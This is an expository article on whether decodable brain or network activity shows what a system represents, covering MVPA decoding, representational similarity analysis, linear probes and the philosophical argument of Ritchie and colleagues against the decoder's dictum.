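# The decoder's dictum: does decodable or geometrically matching activity show what a system represents?

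## What decoding and similarity analysis measure

In cognitive neuroscience, the decoder's dictum is the rule that if researchers can decode information from patterns of brain activity, they have strong evidence that those patterns represent it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein named the rule in *Decoding the Brain* (2017) and argued that it is false. Decoding here means training a computer program to tell from recorded activity what a person was seeing, hearing or remembering. It is one of a family of methods called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), which look for information in the pattern across many measurements rather than in their average. Researchers use much the same technique on artificial neural networks, and some draw the same kind of conclusion from it.

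Neuroscientists use the word "representation" in several ways. Ritchie and colleagues use it in a modest sense, in which a representation is an internal state of a system that carries information and plays its part in the system because of that information. The state itself, such as the firing of a group of neurons, is the vehicle, and what it stands for, such as a line that leans to the left, is its content. Decoding research generally assumes that the vehicles in the brain are population codes, in which many neurons carry the information jointly. A single neuron responds to a range of stimuli, so its firing rate alone is ambiguous, but the pattern of rates across the population can identify the stimulus.

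### A decoding study step by step

Ritchie and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary experiment. On each of many trials, a volunteer in a scanner looks at one of two gratings, striped patches that differ only in the angle of the stripes. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Each measurement comes from one voxel, a block of tissue typically more than two millimetres along each side. The experimenters want to know whether the two gratings produce different patterns of activity.

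The experimenters first measure brain activity and clean the signal. Each trial then yields a list of numbers, one per voxel, and a label for the grating on the screen. Next, they choose which voxels to keep. Here they keep part of the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing in the cortex, which they identify by its anatomy. They could instead have chosen a region by how it responds to another set of stimuli.

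Most studies use a linear decoder, or classifier, which multiplies the activity of each voxel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose the region had just two voxels, and the left-leaning grating produced activity of about 3 in the first and 1 in the second, while the right-leaning grating produced 1 and 3. A decoder with weights of +1 and −1 and a threshold of zero would compute 3 − 1 = 2 for the left-leaning grating and 1 − 3 = −2 for the right-leaning one, so a positive sum would indicate left and a negative sum right. If each trial is plotted as a point on a plane with one axis per voxel, the two gratings produce two clouds of points, and the weights and threshold define a straight line between them. The same arithmetic applies to 500 voxels, where the plane becomes a space of 500 dimensions and the line becomes a flat boundary through it.

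A training procedure finds the weights that best separate the labelled trials. A decoder has one adjustable weight per voxel, which gives it enough freedom to overfit. It can then sort its training trials very well even when the activity contains no information about the stimulus, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. Experimenters therefore hold back part of the data for testing. They might train the decoder on nine of ten scanning runs, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every run has served once as the test. They report the mean accuracy over these tests. With two equally frequent gratings, guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the mean accuracy exceeds 50% by more than chance would explain, the experimenters conclude that the patterns for the two gratings differ.

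The same method works with other kinds of recording. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, applied it to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which recorded the brain's magnetic fields a thousand times a second. Twenty volunteers sorted pictures of 48 objects into animate and inanimate, and the researchers ran the decoding separately at each moment to see when the distinction appeared. They included the tenth of a second before each picture came up, when above-chance decoding would indicate a mistake in the analysis.

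What a decoder's success shows depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. If a decoder can distinguish one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog in new recordings, the two photographs evoke different responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that the same decoder should work on the retina, where responses to cats in general and dogs in general are thoroughly entangled. A decoder that also succeeds with photographs of other cats and dogs gives a better reason to think that the recorded brain region separates the two kinds of animal. But its success doesn't show whether the separation depends on ear shape, eye shape or something else.

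The trained weights also don't reliably show which voxels carry the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a pair of voxels. The first carries the signal plus some noise, and the second carries only noise that rises and falls with the noise in the first. A good decoder gives the second voxel a substantial negative weight because subtracting it reduces the noise in the first, even though the second voxel alone can't distinguish the stimuli.

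### What a regional average hides

In the older method of fMRI analysis, researchers averaged the activity of all the voxels in a region and tested whether the average rose more for one condition than for another. This method can miss differences in the pattern of activity across voxels. In the two-voxel example, the left-leaning and right-leaning gratings both give an average of 2, and the responses differ only in which voxel is more active.

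Studies of average activity had suggested that the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the brain's underside important for recognising objects, contains a few specialised patches. One of them, the fusiform face area, responds most strongly to faces, and some researchers thought it was a module that processes only faces. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) tested instead whether each kind of object has its own pattern of activity across the whole region, with weak responses as much a part of the pattern as strong ones. They scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images.

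Haxby and colleagues correlated patterns instead of training a classifier. They divided each person's data into odd and even scanning runs and compared the patterns from the two halves. If the pattern for chairs in the even runs resembled the odd-run pattern for chairs more than the one for shoes, they counted a correct identification. Chance was again 50%.

Classification from the patterns was correct in 96% of these comparisons. Haxby and colleagues then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. This removed the response peaks that supported the modular view, but accuracy fell only to 94%. Within the small region that responded most to faces, accuracy over all eight categories was still 83%, although for shoes it did not reliably exceed chance. That region's average response alone would have shown little beyond a preference for faces.

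To check whether the patterns reflected brightness, contrast or some other property of the photographs, Haxby and colleagues went back to an earlier experiment with photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. The response to a drawing of a house was more like the response to a photograph of a house than the response to a photograph of something else, and 96% of such comparisons were correct even when the most responsive voxels were excluded. They concluded that the representations of faces and objects in this cortex are "widely distributed and overlapping". The decoder's dictum would justify moving from a measure of how well a researcher can tell the patterns apart to this conclusion about what the brain represents.

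### Probes on artificial networks

A probe is a decoder for an artificial neural network. Such a network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which has a numerical activation. A researcher feeds in many inputs with known labels, records the activations at one layer and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The probes have their own trainable weights, but they leave the network unchanged. Neuroscientific methods inspired this approach (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The main practical difference from brain decoding is that a probe can use the exact activation of every unit, whereas a voxel blurs together the activity of many neurons and the scanner adds noise. Some researchers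 use nonlinear probes, which can pick up information in more complicated formats. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a more flexible probe may give a better estimate of whether information is present at all, while a linear probe tests whether a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

### Measuring similarity between patterns

A decoder's mistakes suggest which activity patterns are more alike, information that its overall accuracy leaves out. In *MVPA-Light*, a paper about a software toolbox, a classifier sorted scans from Haxby and colleagues into all eight categories. When it misclassified a face, it tended to label it a cat, and it tended to confuse lifeless objects with one another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar the patterns are for every pair of stimuli.

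Imagine a region with two voxels and an experiment with four pictures. The face produces activity of 1 in the first voxel and 1 in the second, the cat 1 and 2, the house 4 and 5, and the chair 6 and 4. Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between any two of these points. Face and house differ by 3 in the first voxel and by 4 in the second, so they lie √(9 + 16) = 5 apart. The same sum for every pair fills the dissimilarity matrix:

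| | Face | Cat | House | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Face** | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| **Cat** | 1.0 | 0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| **House** | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| **Chair** | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because each pattern is identical to itself, and the values above the diagonal mirror those below it. The matrix describes the region's representational geometry, the arrangement of its response patterns in activity space. Here the face and the cat are close together, the house and the chair are somewhat farther from each other, and the animals are far from the objects.

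Distance can be measured in other ways, and the choice affects the result. Many studies use the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns and is unaffected by the overall level of activity. If three voxels have activity 1, 2 and 3 in one pattern and 2, 4 and 6 in another, the Euclidean distance between the patterns is 3.7, but the correlation distance is zero.

Each entry of the matrix refers to a pair of pictures, not to voxels, so a researcher can compare two systems that have no parts in common. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, present this as a great convenience. To compare the activity itself, a researcher would first have to decide which voxel in a brain corresponds to which unit in a network, or to which voxel in another person's brain, which usually takes a separate experiment. To compare dissimilarity matrices, the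 researcher only has to show both systems the same pictures.

Let the second system be a network layer with three units. Its activations are 1, 2 and 2 for the face, 0, 0 and 0 for the cat, 2, 3 and 6 for the house, and 4, 4 and 7 for the chair. The six distances in each system, with their ranks from smallest to largest, are:

| Pair | Brain region (rank) | Network layer (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Face and cat | 1.0 (1) | 3.0 (2) |
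| House and chair | 2.2 (2) | 2.4 (1) |
| Cat and house | 4.2 (3) | 7.0 (5) |
| Face and house | 5.0 (4) | 4.2 (3) |
| Cat and chair | 5.4 (5) | 9.0 (6) |
| Face and chair | 5.8 (6) | 6.2 (4) |

To compare the matrices, the researcher correlates the two columns. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, advise correlating the ranks rather than the distances, because a scanner may stretch or squeeze the true distances unevenly, which makes their order safer to predict. The differences between the ranks in the table are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 12. Spearman's formula for n pairs is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which with n = 6 gives 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. A value of 1 would mean that the two systems order all the pairs alike. Like the brain region, this layer separates animals from objects, but it places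 the cat farther from the objects than it places the face, while the brain region does the reverse.

A correlation of 0.66 from four pictures could easily be due to chance. The usual test is to shuffle the picture labels in one matrix, recompute the correlation, and see how often a random labelling gives a correlation at least as high, but four pictures allow only 24 orderings. Nili and colleagues demonstrate their toolbox on responses to 92 images, which make 4,186 pairs.

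A formula links the distances used in similarity analysis to decoding accuracy, but a single decoding score does not determine most of the geometry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw several imaginary regions in which a linear decoder could separate two categories. In one, all the members of a category share a single pattern, so only the category can be decoded. In another, the members form two parallel lines, with each item directly opposite one from the other category. These two regions would have quite different dissimilarity matrices. Kriegeskorte and Kievit make the stronger claim that the geometry defines the nature of the representation.

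### Carried, usable and used information

Suppose someone sends a camper a photograph of a lion beside the tents. The camper's phone could display the file as rows of hexadecimal digits, which carry the information that a lion is there, but no human reader could extract it in time. Displaying the picture makes the information usable, but the camper uses it only if they look at the screen and stay in the car. The contrast between the digits and the picture comes from Alain and Bengio, who remark that the digits in their own illustration hold more information than the image beside them.

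In a brain or a network, carried information is whatever the activity correlates with. Usable information is what a later stage could read out, given its format, and used information is what a later stage does read out. From one stage to the next, the amount carried can fall while the amount usable rises. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a chain of processing stages can lose information about its input but never add any. The retina therefore has all the information about a visual stimulus that any later brain area has. Yet Alain and Bengio found that the error rate of linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell with depth, from 94% of test images near the input to 31% after the last block of layers. The deeper layers had no more information about the image than the earlier ones, but they had it in a form that a linear probe could use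 more easily.

Neuroscientists often take linear decodability as a sign that the brain can use the information, but this inference is not secure, and Ritchie and colleagues reject it for most brain data. The reasoning is that a neuron, in the simplest models, adds up weighted inputs much as a linear decoder does, so one downstream neuron with suitable connections could extract whatever the decoder can. Many researchers call linearly decodable information explicit. In Kriegeskorte and Kievit's example, an object's category is implicit in the retina and explicit in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

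Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word "represent" in more than one of these senses. Kriegeskorte and Kievit's glossary defines "represented information" as any difference between stimuli that one could in principle decode, which is carried information. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a pattern represents something only if it serves to convey information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue that much of neuroscience studies what information an experimenter can get from the recorded activity, when the core question is what information the rest of the brain can get from it.

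For some purposes, it is enough that activity carries information. A brain–machine interface that steers a cursor or an artificial limb needs a signal that correlates with the intended movement, and its engineers pay little attention to whether their decoder works as the brain does. Similarly, if a probe can recover a speaker's identity from a speech model's activations, that matters for privacy whether or not the model relies on that information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) counts this among the good uses of probes.

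Explaining how a brain or a network works requires more than a decoding score or a matching geometry. When neuroscientists report that a region represents faces or a remembered image, they mean that the region's activity plays a role in the brain because of that content, yet a score or a geometry is often a large part of their evidence. Claims about AI systems can rest on the same inference. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on activations from the twelfth layer of the language model Llama-3-8B and could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The paper infers that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" by its early to middle layers. But activations can also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*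 (2026) warns. The 94% accuracy is therefore equally consistent with a model whose answers depend on that truth signal and one that would give the same answers without it.

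## The decoder's dictum and the argument against it

Ritchie and colleagues (published online in 2017, in print in 2019) noticed that neuroscientists often relied on the decoder's dictum but rarely explained why it should be true. They assembled a case for it from assumptions that researchers had stated in various places, then argued that one of those assumptions fails.

### The case for the dictum

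The case for the dictum has four premises. The first is that if a decoder can distinguish the activity patterns from two experimental conditions, those patterns carry information about the conditions. The second is that if the brain represents something in a population code, there must be some way to decode it, because otherwise it would not be a code. Both premises seem uncontroversial, but they do not imply the dictum. The second is that representation implies decodability, and the dictum is the converse.

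The third premise links natural information to representation. An event carries natural information about whatever reliably causes it, as smoke does about fire. On a view close to that of the philosopher Fred Dretske, a representation is a state that carries natural information in a format that lets it function as a carrier of that information. The format requirement excludes object category in the retina, for example, because that information is only implicit there. Whether information counts as explicit depends on what is supposed to read it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare this to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for someone with the key.

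According to the fourth premise, a linear decoder is similar enough to the brain's own read-out to stand in for it, since a later neuron may also compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that the neuron would need input from enough of the activity pattern. Ritchie and colleagues quote Misaki and colleagues, who called linearly decodable information "directly available". Anyone who accepts all four premises can infer from a linear decoder's success that the information is in a format the brain can read, and therefore that the brain represents it.

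A standard philosophical objection to such arguments is that a state can carry information about something without representing it. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few philosophers would say that it represents excitement in the way a thought does. Ritchie and colleagues agree that representation takes more than information, and their own modest definition requires that a state play its role in the system because of the information it carries. But they are willing to grant that information partly or even wholly determines what a neural representation is about. Their objection is that the experimenters don't know which information the decoder used. In V1, for instance, neurons represent the orientation of a grating and fMRI decoders can identify it, yet researchers still disagree about which feature of the signal makes the decoding possible.

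### Greedy decoders

Researchers already reject the dictum for nonlinear decoders. If a powerful image-recognition network were trained to name objects from recordings of the retina, its success would show that the retina carries the necessary information, but the network would be recognising the objects, not the retina. Kamitani and Tong (2005) warned that the results of nonlinear methods may reflect the tuning of the algorithm instead of that of the neurons. Naselaris and colleagues (2011) wrote that a sufficiently powerful nonlinear classifier could in theory decode almost any feature from a brain region. Ritchie and colleagues call such methods "informationally greedy", meaning that they use anything in the data that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

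The example of the retina gives a better reason to ban nonlinear decoders than the claim that the brain can read only linear codes. A flexible decoder can perform a computation that the recorded region has not performed, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the region or the decoder performed it. The claim about the brain, which some researchers use to defend the ban, is doubtful. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) points out that even single neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs and that the brain, as a deep network, can approximate codes of any complexity. A person's visual system, for example, gets from the retina's signals to the names of objects.

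Ritchie and colleagues' central claim is that linear decoders are greedy too. A linear decoder and a neuron may both compute weighted sums, but their weights can differ. In the earlier example, one grating produced activity of 3 and 1, the other produced 1 and 3, and weights of +1 and −1 separated them. If these were the responses of two neurons, a later neuron that weighted both by +1 would get 4 for either grating. It would be as linear as the decoder, but it couldn't tell the gratings apart. If no other neuron received these signals, the brain would not use the difference between them.

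The problem grows with the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent ways it can vary. If one neuron responds with 1 to blue and 0 to green, and another with 1 to a square and 0 to a diamond, no weighted sum of the two can separate blue squares and green diamonds from blue diamonds and green squares. Suppose a third neuron responds with 1 to blue squares and 0 to everything else. Weights of −1, −1 and +2 then give 0 for both blue squares and green diamonds, and −1 for the other two combinations. A linear decoder can now sort the stimuli into these two groups, although no neuron responds to the grouping as such. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, the number of such classifications a linear decoder can make grows exponentially with dimensionality.

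Recordings from monkeys suggest that this happens in practice. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons in two macaques that saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, predicted a reward, and the other two combinations did not. The shapes were also either narrow or broad, which did not affect the reward. Early in training, linear decoders could read colour, shape and the rewarded combination from the neurons. As the monkeys learned, the combination remained decodable, but colour, shape and width became harder to decode. The two colours, shapes and widths make eight stimuli, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Mean decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions also fell with learning. In a different experiment, *Neural representational geometries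 reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* reports that in one of two monkeys, almost every two-way grouping of the conditions was linearly decodable while the cue was on the screen, and calls this unsurprising.

If linear decodability were enough for explicit representation, that monkey's neurons would explicitly represent almost every arbitrary grouping of the conditions. That is hard to believe, but the extra information could still be useful. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional activity may help an animal that does not yet know which features matter, because it keeps many possible rules available.

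Ritchie and colleagues add two further reasons for caution. First, a linear model's success doesn't show that its weights are right. Psychologists have found that such models can predict decisions surprisingly well even when someone assigns the weights more or less arbitrarily. Second, successful decoding doesn't guarantee that the information lies in a distributed pattern. In a simulation by Davis and colleagues (2014), decoding reliably detected a signal that was not a multivariate pattern, even though the usual analysis of average activity missed it.

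They conclude that decoding shows only that information is latent in the activity, and cannot show that the brain uses it or even could use it. The claim about what the brain could use is the most contentious. Baker and colleagues agree that linear decoding cannot show whether the brain uses information, but they treat it as a standard measure of whether the information is in a usable format. They also admit that this measure may be too strict, because neurons can perform nonlinear operations, or too lax, because neurons are sparsely connected and there may be no single neuron that receives the combination of signals the decoder needs. A region must also have connections through which its activity can affect the rest of the brain. With recordings from individual neurons, linear decodability gives at least some reason to think that a later neuron could read the information. With fMRI the reason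 is much weaker, because no neuron receives voxels as its input.

### Strong evidence and sufficient evidence

Ritchie and colleagues state their conclusion in several forms, some stronger than others. They write that decodability does not entail that the decoder uses the same information as the brain, that it is a poor guide to representation, and that it provides no reasonable grounds for inferring representation. The argument from greed most directly supports the first of these, which is the weakest. That claim is compatible with the dictum, which holds that decodability is strong evidence of representation, because strong evidence can sometimes mislead.

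A positive medical test can be strong evidence of a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* describes a hypothetical tuberculosis test that is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 1% of people who don't. A positive result is strong evidence because it is 99 times as likely with the disease as without it. Yet if only one person in 10,000 has tuberculosis, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Coraci and Cevolani (2022), in *L'analisi bayesiana dell'inferenza inversa in neuroscienza*, warn that neuroscientists blur this distinction between support and probability when they routinely give all hypotheses the same starting probability. A critic who found one healthy person with a positive result would show that the test isn't conclusive, but would need to know how often healthy people test positive to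 show that it is weak evidence.

The same reasoning applies to decoding. Let R be the hypothesis that a pattern represents some feature, and D the finding that a decoder can read the feature from it. Bayes's theorem then gives:

P(R given D) / P(not R given D) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(D given R) / P(D given not R)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds of representation before the experiment. The second, the Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence. If decoders nearly always succeed when the brain represents a feature and rarely succeed when it doesn't, the factor is large. If they succeed about as often either way, the factor is close to 1, and successful decoding should hardly change the odds.

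Neuroscientists have applied this approach to a related inference, called reverse inference, in which a researcher concludes from activity in a brain region that a person is engaged in a particular mental process. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe how Russell Poldrack tested it in 2006. He used a database of 749 papers to measure how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with language, supports the conclusion that someone is processing language. The Bayes factor was only 2.3, which Poldrack described as a "positive but relatively weak increase of confidence". Activity in a region is weak evidence for any one kind of task if the region responds during many kinds.

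For decoding, the quantity in dispute is how often a decoder succeeds when the brain does not represent the feature. This can happen in two ways. The activity may carry no information about the feature and the result may be a statistical fluke, which good experimenters keep to about 5% of cases. Or the activity may carry a trace of the feature that the brain doesn't use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a decoder finds a feature 90% of the time when the activity carries it, used or unused, and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many unrepresented features leave a trace:

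| Unrepresented features that leave a trace | Decoding succeeds without representation | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.1 |

Ritchie and colleagues' examples show that the share in the first column is above zero, but not how large it is. The monkey recordings suggest that it can be high for arbitrary groupings in the prefrontal cortex. It may also be high in the visual cortex of mice, where *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons* reports that decoders could tell scrambled from unscrambled stimuli in most layers and areas, so success in any one area did little to distinguish it from the others. By contrast, linear decoders decode object categories poorly from the retina, so their success in the inferior temporal cortex is more informative. On this reading, a decoder is greedy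 if it often succeeds without representation. Nonlinear decoders are greedier than linear ones, and the case against the dictum depends on how much greedier they are.

Better data can weaken successful decoding as evidence that the brain represents a feature. With more trials and less noise, a decoder can detect fainter traces, so it succeeds more often on features that the brain ignores. Successful decoding is good evidence that the activity carries some information, but it can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the stimuli. A decoder is equally likely to succeed whichever of them the brain represents, so the Bayes factor between those two hypotheses is exactly 1.

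The argument therefore refutes the dictum as a general rule, because the strength of the evidence depends on something that a decoding score does not measure. Some decoding results could still be strong evidence. Ritchie and colleagues allow something close to this when they write that decodability can help support conclusions about representation if it converges with other evidence. Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024), in *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation*, also favour judging reverse inferences case by case, by how well the proposed mental process explains the activity.

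### Three objections

Ritchie and colleagues quote influential papers as evidence that some neuroscientists believe the dictum. Kamitani and Tong decoded the orientation of gratings from the visual cortex and proposed that their approach could be used to study "many types of mental content". Hung and colleagues decoded the identity and category of objects from neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, and wrote that their approach could "characterize the information represented in a cortical area". Woolgar and colleagues turned to MVPA because researchers using older methods had struggled to determine the representational content of frontal and parietal regions that are active in many different tasks.

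These passages show that researchers use decoding to study representation, but a researcher could write any of them without thinking that decoding alone is strong evidence. An experiment that Weiskopf describes in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* fits the dictum more closely. Soon and colleagues (2013) asked people to decide freely whether to add or subtract numbers. Decoders could predict the decision from two brain regions with 59% accuracy four seconds before people became aware of it. The researchers took this as evidence of an unconscious intention, and wrote that good classification implied that a cluster of voxels encoded information about the person's "specific current intention".

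Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge that some decoding studies do not rely on the dictum. Harrison and Tong (2009), for example, decoded a stimulus from V1 while people held it in memory, which suggested that the brain recruits V1 to preserve the stimulus for later recall. Ritchie and colleagues count this as a claim about what the region does rather than what it represents. But a region that preserves information about a stimulus for later use comes close to meeting their definition of representation.

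A second objection is that the dictum might hold for the regions where decoding works best. Baker and colleagues give an example of researchers reasoning this way: face identity is easier to decode from the anterior inferotemporal cortex than from the fusiform face area, so the anterior region is more likely to represent it. Ritchie and colleagues reply that information may be easiest to decode from a region for reasons unrelated to how the brain itself reads out that information. With fMRI, for instance, the direction of motion is easier to decode from V1 than from V5, the area that specialises in motion. The proposal would also treat poor decoding as a sign that a region does not represent something, which is unreliable too. In monkeys, Dubois and colleagues (2015) could not decode face identity with fMRI from regions where single neurons clearly distinguish individual faces. Decoding may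 be poor simply because the experimenters chose the wrong stimuli or decoder, or because fMRI is too coarse to pick up the neural code.

The third objection is that if the decoded pattern predicts what people do, the brain presumably uses the information. Ritchie and colleagues accept that such a link is valuable evidence but deny that it is sufficient. The information in a region may correlate with the information that drives behaviour even if the brain reads the latter from somewhere else. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether people experience a visual illusion. Ritchie and colleagues say this is because early processing modulates the later processing that determines behaviour.

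This reply depends on already knowing that V1 deals mainly with simple features such as edges and brightness. In a region we know less about, a link to behaviour would still be evidence that the brain uses the information rather than ignores it. Ritchie and colleagues themselves recommend using behavioural evidence, provided a psychological model connects the structure of the activity to what people do.

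### Prediction without explanation

Weiskopf, a philosopher, makes a related argument about mental processes instead of content. Reverse inference, which infers a mental process from brain activity, can be predictive or functional. In predictive reverse inference, the activity is a reliable sign that the process is under way. In functional reverse inference, the researcher also claims that the activity is a sign of the process because the activity's function is to carry it out. Weiskopf compares a merely predictive signal to a biomarker, such as haemoglobin A1C for diabetes. If one brain region carries out a process and always activates a second region, activity in either region predicts the process equally well, but only activity in the first explains it.

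Weiskopf argues against the principle that if a decoder can distinguish the activity patterns from two tasks, the tasks involve different mental processes. He finds it implicit in the work of Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan, who argued that MVPA solves an old problem with reverse inference. Most brain regions take part in many mental processes, so researchers can infer little about what a region is doing in a new study from its activity in earlier ones. A decoder avoids this problem because researchers train and test it within the same experiment. They can measure directly how reliably the patterns differ, without assuming anything about the function of any region.

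Weiskopf objects that decoders are too sensitive. If people respond with different movements in two tasks, a decoder may distinguish the tasks by activity in the motor cortex, even though the movements have nothing to do with the process under study. Researchers can exclude the motor cortex, but they can't do the same when the irrelevant signal lies in the region they are studying. Two voxels whose average activity is the same in both tasks may still help a decoder if they are noisier in one task.

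The decoder's weights can also be unstable. When Rasmussen and colleagues (2012) varied a setting that controls how complex the weights may be, their decoder's accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, while the correlation between weight maps from repeated training rose from 0 to 0.5. The most accurate decoders therefore had the least consistent voxel weights. In a comparison of several methods that concentrate the weights on a few regions, the best-performing methods identified the same five regions as most important but used between 10 and 106 regions in total.

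The weights also don't measure causes. In most decoding studies the stimulus comes before the brain activity, so the decoder predicts a cause from its effect. Even when the brain activity comes before the behaviour, a region that helps cause the behaviour may get a weight of zero because other regions make it redundant for prediction. Weiskopf adds that a decoder can't distinguish a difference in what the brain represents from a difference in how it uses its representations.

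The objection about sensitivity weakens Del Pinal and Nathan's position the most. Unstable weights are a serious problem for identifying which region carries out a process, but Weiskopf concedes that they may not matter when the question is only whether two tasks differ. Del Pinal and Nathan seem content with that narrower question.

Weiskopf argues that decoding still doesn't settle the broader question of what function a brain region performs. Knops and colleagues (2009) trained a decoder to tell leftward from rightward eye movements using activity in the parietal cortex, and it was about 70% accurate. They then applied it, unchanged, to activity from the same region while people did arithmetic, treating rightward as addition and leftward as subtraction. It was right about 55% of the time overall, 61% for addition and 49% for subtraction. They concluded that the region takes part in computations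 for both eye movements and arithmetic. But the decoder did no better than guessing on subtraction, and the result doesn't establish whether the region handles eye movements, some part of addition or a more general operation that both require.

These objections reflect a worry about the aims of neuroscience. Machine-learning tools are designed for accurate prediction, and some researchers now recommend prediction as a goal in itself. Bzdok and Ioannidis (2019), for instance, describe an investigator who tests a model on new data without necessarily worrying about how it works. Weiskopf sees nothing wrong with this for brain–computer interfaces or medical diagnosis, but thinks neuroscience would lose something if researchers stopped asking why their predictions succeed. He proposes using decoding earlier in research, to find regions worth investigating and to establish facts that a later explanation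 must account for. Calzavarini and Cevolani defend a similar role for what they call weak reverse inference, which picks out hypotheses to test without providing a reason to accept them.

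## Replies from neuroscientists

Neuroscientists who work with decoding have mostly not tried to defend the dictum. Of four papers from 2017 to 2026 that examine what decoding can show, three cite Ritchie and colleagues, and all three agree with them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas cite them when conceding that researchers "sometimes jump too easily" from finding information to claiming a representation. Hebart and Chris Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, cite them when warning of a false sense of certainty that decoding measures representational content directly. Ben Baker and colleagues, in *Use and usability*, cite them for the point that easily decoded information may go unused.

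The fourth paper, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (2019), gives the fullest defence of linear decoding, but it defends the method in general and does not mention Ritchie and colleagues. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte co-wrote three of the four papers, so the concessions and the defence come partly from the same person.

### Limiting the claim

The most modest reply is that decoding was never meant to show as much as the dictum requires. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, decoding reveals the products of the brain's computations but not the process. A successful decoder shows that a region contains a certain kind of information in a format the decoder can use. This supports some theories of the region over others, but only weakly, because many different computations could yield the same information.

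Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a decoder of stimuli can't serve as a model of the brain, because it works backwards, from the brain's activity to its cause. Later brain regions have to turn that activity into something else, such as a decision or a movement, and have no need to recover the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make an exception for decoders that predict what a person will do, ideally including the person's errors and reaction times. Such a decoder runs in the same direction as the brain, so it can serve as a rough model of how activity in a brain region leads to behaviour. They add that few studies use decoders this way.

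Predicting better than chance is not enough to support a model, even one that runs in the right direction, from stimuli to brain activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas compare such a result to a significant linear correlation, which shows that two quantities are related but not that the relationship is a straight line. Better-than-chance prediction likewise shows that the activity and the stimuli are related, but not that the brain computes what the model computes. A bad model with enough adjustable parameters can also predict better than chance. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend comparing several models by how much of the predictable variation each one explains.

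Middling accuracy is also ambiguous. If a decoder tells cats from dogs 70% of the time, the region may separate the two categories perfectly, with the errors coming from noise in the measurements, or the region's own patterns for cats and dogs may overlap.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas prefer to test theories of what a region computes with encoding models, which predict activity from a description of the stimulus. An encoding model has to account for a region's responses to every stimulus, whereas a decoder has to find only one distinction. But encoding models don't settle which features a region represents either. Suppose a model describes each picture by its roundness, R, and its size, S, and finds that a voxel's response is 3R + S. This equals 2(R + S) + (R − S), so a model with the features "roundness plus size" and "roundness minus size" would predict the voxel equally well. Diedrichsen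 uses the term "feature fallacy" for inferring from a model's success that the brain uses that model's features. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by making assumptions about which weights are likely, but infinitely many sets of features remain equivalent.

Hebart and Baker limit the claim differently, by distinguishing decoding for prediction, which aims at high accuracy, from decoding for interpretation, which aims to understand the brain. Their main example is a 2006 competition in Pittsburgh, in which teams used fMRI recordings to predict how viewers had rated film segments for objects, locations, sounds and emotions. The winners were data scientists who admitted they had known little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier used were in the fluid-filled ventricles and other areas where the signal is mostly physiological noise. The classifier may have relied on head movements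 and changes in bodily rhythms. The next year, the competition included a separate prize for contributions to neuroscience.

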